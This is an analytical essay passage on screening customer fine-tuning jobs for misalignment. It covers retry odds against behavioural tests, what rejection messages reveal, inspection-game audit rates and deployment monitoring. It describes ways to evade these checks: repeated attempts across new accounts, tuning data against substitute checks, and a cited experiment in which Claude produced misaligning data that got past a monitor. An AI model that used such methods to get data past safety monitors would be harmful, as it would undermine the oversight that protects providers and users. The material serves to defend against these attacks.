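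None of this applies to behaviour that no prompt in the bank can reveal. A model whose only bad behaviour is of this kind has a failure rate of zero on the bank, so it would pass with 560 prompts or with all 10,000. If exactly one prompt in the bank exposes the behaviour, a draw of 560 includes it 5.6% of the time, and even then one bad answer is well within the limit. Dubiński and colleagues' work on conditional misalignment showed that such gaps can arise unintentionally. A hostile customer can also look for them. An auditing agent that chooses its questions after reading the dataset can catch some of what the bank misses, but Egler and colleagues concede that, at a 56.2% detection rate, attackers can still frequently get past it.

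### Ten tries at a 5% chance

The 5% miss rate applies to one test. If a customer submits ten models that all fail at exactly 5%, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%.

The customer needs an average of 20 attempts to pass once. The average fine-tuning job in Egler and colleagues' experiments cost $120, so 20 attempts would cost $2,400. If the provider doesn't charge for failed jobs, the customer pays only for the one that passes.

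The simplest defence is to count attempts and make the test harder after a failure. The tightened plan from the section on tracking results, which allows 15 bad answers instead of 19, passes only about 0.5% of models that fail at 5%. It changes the odds as follows:

| Attempts | Same test every time | Tightened test after the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
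| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 50 | 92% | 26% |

The tightened plan also holds 10% of acceptable models, including some from honest customers who have fixed the problem. With a longer test of about 860 prompts, the provider can lower the miss rate to 0.5% while keeping the false alarm rate at 1%. Only resubmissions would need the longer test, so it would add little to the provider's total testing.

Drawing new prompts for each attempt stops the customer from learning the old ones, but it also gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. If the dataset has hardly changed, the provider can avoid both problems by drawing new prompts, adding the new answers to the old ones and judging the total. After ten attempts with a model that fails 5% of the time, the provider would have about 280 bad answers in 5,600, far more than the 112 expected at a 2% failure rate. This doesn't work if the customer changes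 the data substantially each time, because the results then describe different models.

Counting attempts doesn't help if a customer can open a new account for each one. Ten accounts with one try each have the same 40% chance as one account with ten, and no account has more than one failure on its record, so charts for single customers wouldn't reveal the repeated attempts either. The provider therefore has to link accounts, for instance by payment details, company registration or near-identical training files. Some links will be wrong, because two clients of the same consultancy may well submit similar files and many customers use the same public datasets. A link is therefore a good reason to run a longer test, but a poor reason to accuse the customer.

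OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and no longer lets new organisations start using it, which happens to close this route. Few providers that want to grow would turn away new fine-tuning customers as a defence.

Honest customers also try again after failing. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* did so to find out whether OpenAI's test had changed. Counting attempts alone doesn't distinguish such customers from attackers, so repeated failures should lead to a longer test and then to review by a person.

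### What a rejection message should reveal

Customers learn something about the test from each rejection, and they learn more when the result is more detailed. A pass-or-fail verdict has two possible values, while a list of which of 13 categories failed has 8,192, although most of those rarely occur. An exact score is even more useful to a customer who is experimenting, because it shows whether the last change brought the data closer to passing, even when both versions failed.

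An exact score helps a customer more when every test uses the same prompts. A fall from 31 bad answers to 27 is then probably a real improvement on those prompts. If each test draws new prompts at random, two tests of the same model, with a 5% rate of bad answers, typically differ by about 7 bad answers, so a fall of 4 is little evidence of improvement. Drawing new prompts for each test therefore makes it safer to explain the result to the customer.

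Current messages vary in detail. A sample message in Microsoft's documentation for its training data scan lists the types of harm found, such as violence and self-harm, and includes a request to fix the data. The message Ayala received also included a count, "violence (70)", and a field for the line numbers of sample records. OpenAI's refusal message for training files includes none of these details.

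Customers use the feedback from a rejection to decide what to try next. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Yovel Cohen learned only that the problem was violence, and wrote a program to remove duplicate records and run the rest through OpenAI's moderation software at a very strict setting. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked*, whose file had worked with GPT-3.5, ran a similar check at the same setting and found nothing to remove. Both customers were apparently honest, but they tested their files against a substitute for the real check, as an attacker would. The vague messages didn't prevent this and only made an honest customer less likely to find the fault.

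Customers can learn to pass a provider's check by practising against it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had one of Anthropic's Claude models try to produce data that would misalign a small research model without being caught by a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The experiment deliberately favoured Claude, since it could practise against the monitor and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences. Each attempt against a provider's check normally costs a customer money, takes time or leaves a failure on the record. But the search no longer needs a patient human expert, so a provider can't count on customers giving up.

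The result concerns data screening and doesn't show that the finished models would have passed a behavioural test. It suggests that a provider should run this kind of search against its own scan before a customer does, and use the data that get through to improve the scan.

The provider still owes honest customers an explanation, but how much detail it can safely give depends on the check. When records openly break the rules, showing the customer which ones gives away little, since an attacker who wrote them already knows. When the finished model fails, the provider can report how much worse it did than its parent in each category, as suggested earlier, but rounding the results is safer. "Clearly worse on privacy" is enough for an honest customer to choose safety examples, and it doesn't show an attacker whether their last change brought the score down by half a point. The provider should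 keep the test prompts secret.

After a second or third failure, the provider could stop sending automatic details and have a person explain the result. A customer with a real product will usually agree to talk, but someone running fifty accounts probably won't. Even if they do, the delay slows their search for a dataset that passes. The delay will sometimes be unfair to a small customer who can't wait a week, which is a reason to make the first explanation detailed.

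### Inspection games

Even with these defences, some hostile jobs will pass the routine checks. An expert who spends hours on one model might find what the checks missed, but no provider could do that for 10,000 jobs a month. So the provider has to decide how many of the jobs that passed to audit this deeply, and which ones.

Arms-control researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party, which may have an interest in cheating, keeps to a legal obligation such as a treaty. The ideal inspection scheme removes the incentive to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the same approach in accounting, insurance and environmental control, and treats it as an extension of ordinary statistical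 testing.

The smallest version has two players with two choices each. The customer submits an honest job or a hostile one, and the provider audits it or doesn't. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and the audit always finds the fault:

| | Honest job | Hostile job |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Provider −1, customer 0 | Provider −1, customer −90 |
| No audit | Provider 0, customer 0 | Provider −100, customer +10 |

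The provider has to choose at random which jobs to audit, because no fixed choice is stable. If it never audits, customers can benefit from submitting hostile jobs. If it audits everything, nobody submits a hostile job, so the audits waste money and the provider is tempted to stop. A predictable pattern also fails, because a customer who knows that the provider audits every tenth job will submit hostile jobs among the other nine.

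If it audits with probability *p*, a hostile job earns the customer on average

10 × (1 − *p*) − 90 × *p* = 10 − 100*p*.

This is zero when *p* is 10%. In general, with a gain *G* from an undetected hostile job and a penalty *L* for a detected one, the audit rate at which cheating stops paying is

*p* = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

This is a special case of a formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014). The provider's own costs don't appear in it. With no penalty, the provider has to audit every job, which means 10,000 deep audits a month for the illustrative provider. If the penalty is only 10, because the customer loses an account that is easy to replace, the provider has to audit half of all jobs. With a penalty of 990, auditing 1% is enough, or 100 jobs a month.

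Audits that miss some hostile jobs have to happen more often. If an audit detects a share *d* of hostile jobs, the required audit rate is *G* / [*d*(*G* + *L*)], where *G* is the customer's gain and *L* is the penalty. At the auditing agent's detection rate of 56.2%, a job that would need a 10% audit rate under perfect detection needs 18%. When the gain and the penalty are equal, the required rate is 89%. With no penalty, it exceeds 100%, so auditing alone can't deter anyone in that case.

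Announcing the audit rate also helps. In the example, if both sides choose in secret, the stable outcome is that the provider audits 10% of jobs and 1% of jobs are hostile, which costs the provider an average of 1 unit per job. If the provider publicly commits to a rate slightly above 10%, a hostile job loses money on average, so a calculating customer submits none. The provider then pays only for the audits, or about 0.1 units per job. Michael Maschler described this advantage in 1966, and von Stengel extends it to games with repeated violations. The commitment has to be believable, because once nobody cheats, the provider could save money by quietly skipping the audits. Von Stengel's inspector uses a randomising device with a verifiable probability. A provider could let an outside auditor confirm how many jobs it audited and how it selected them.

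When audits are scarce, their timing matters. Melvin Dresher introduced a game in which an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods, and the other side can see how many have been used. Suppose a provider can audit only one of a customer's ten jobs, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected. The best plan gives each of the first nine jobs a 1 in 11 chance of being audited and the tenth a 2 in 11 chance. The last job needs a higher chance because a customer can wait until then and cheat only if the audit has already happened.

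Once an arms inspector has no visits left, the inspected party can cheat without risking an inspection. A provider with a monthly quota of audits should therefore hide from customers when the quota has run out, or decide on each job separately, with the same probability of an audit on the last day of the month as on the first. The provider can also audit a model without telling the customer, whereas an arms inspector can't visit a factory in secret.

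These models depend on attackers' gains and penalties, which nobody knows for real attackers, and some attackers may not weigh them at all. Von Stengel's model also assumes that the inspector never accuses an innocent party, but real audits sometimes produce false accusations. This limits how far the provider can raise the penalty, because a penalty of 990 would also fall on honest customers whose models looked suspicious. Large penalties therefore need evidence of intent as well as a bad score. The threat of losing access also weakens as a service nears its end. OpenAI's remaining customers can't create new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027, so a ban in December 2026 would take very little away from them.

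### What remains for later checks

Harmful behaviour that no test prompt revealed must still appear in use if the customer is to benefit from it, so a provider that hosts the model can monitor for it there. Each harmful exchange gives the monitor another chance to catch the behaviour. If the monitor detects only 5% of harmful exchanges, independently of one another, it has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten and a more than 99% chance of flagging at least one of a hundred. Repetition doesn't help with harm that the monitor can never detect, and some harm will already have happened by the first flag.

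OpenAI's guidance on safety checks for GPT-5 describes how it acts on such monitoring. OpenAI sorts requests by risk and may first hold back an answer while it runs more checks. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels, it gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model.

Many organisations have thousands of users, so OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that they send a stable, anonymised identifier for each one. This lets OpenAI block one user instead of the whole organisation, though it currently restricts individual identifiers only for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A user could evade a block by opening a new account, just as they could evade a count of attempts, so OpenAI also tells organisations to stop blocked users from doing so.

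Checking who a customer is makes both defences stronger. A verified company has more to lose because it can't easily replace its account. Verification also lets providers give some customers more freedom. OpenAI, for example, runs a special access programme for organisations that need a less restricted service for beneficial work in the life sciences. A fine-tuning provider could similarly offer detailed test results, or parent models with more dangerous abilities, only to verified customers. These customers still need the standard test, since confirming a company's identity doesn't show how its data will affect the model.

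The provider can also limit the harm in advance by choosing which models customers may tune. According to a customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, OpenAI offered only GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning in spring 2026, and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. Customers could not tune OpenAI's newer models, so a successful attacker would have obtained a damaged copy of an older one. As the customer pointed out, this also restricts honest work. It does little for safety if an equally capable open-weight model is available.

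### Most harmful jobs are probably accidents

Some customers, such as a cattle breeder whose model gives bad hiring advice, have never thought about the provider's test prompts. The statistical assumptions hold fairly well for them, because the damage doesn't depend on which prompts the provider will draw, and earlier jobs are some guide to later ones. But honest customers also retry and adjust their data after a failure, which weakens the assumptions, and a model that passes on the tenth attempt may have passed by luck.

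Results for accidental and deliberate harm need to be reported separately. Suppose 1,000 of the illustrative provider's 10,000 monthly jobs are harmful, 990 by accident and 10 on purpose. If the accidental ones fail 5% of the prompts and the deliberate ones always pass, one standard test stops about 940 of the 1,000, which is a very good result. But the deliberate jobs' share of harmful jobs rises from 1% of those submitted to about 17% of those that get through.

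A provider that measures its miss rate on accidental damage should not use that rate as an estimate for deliberate attacks. To estimate the miss rate for attacks, it has to hire people to attack its own service and count how many attempts they need to succeed.
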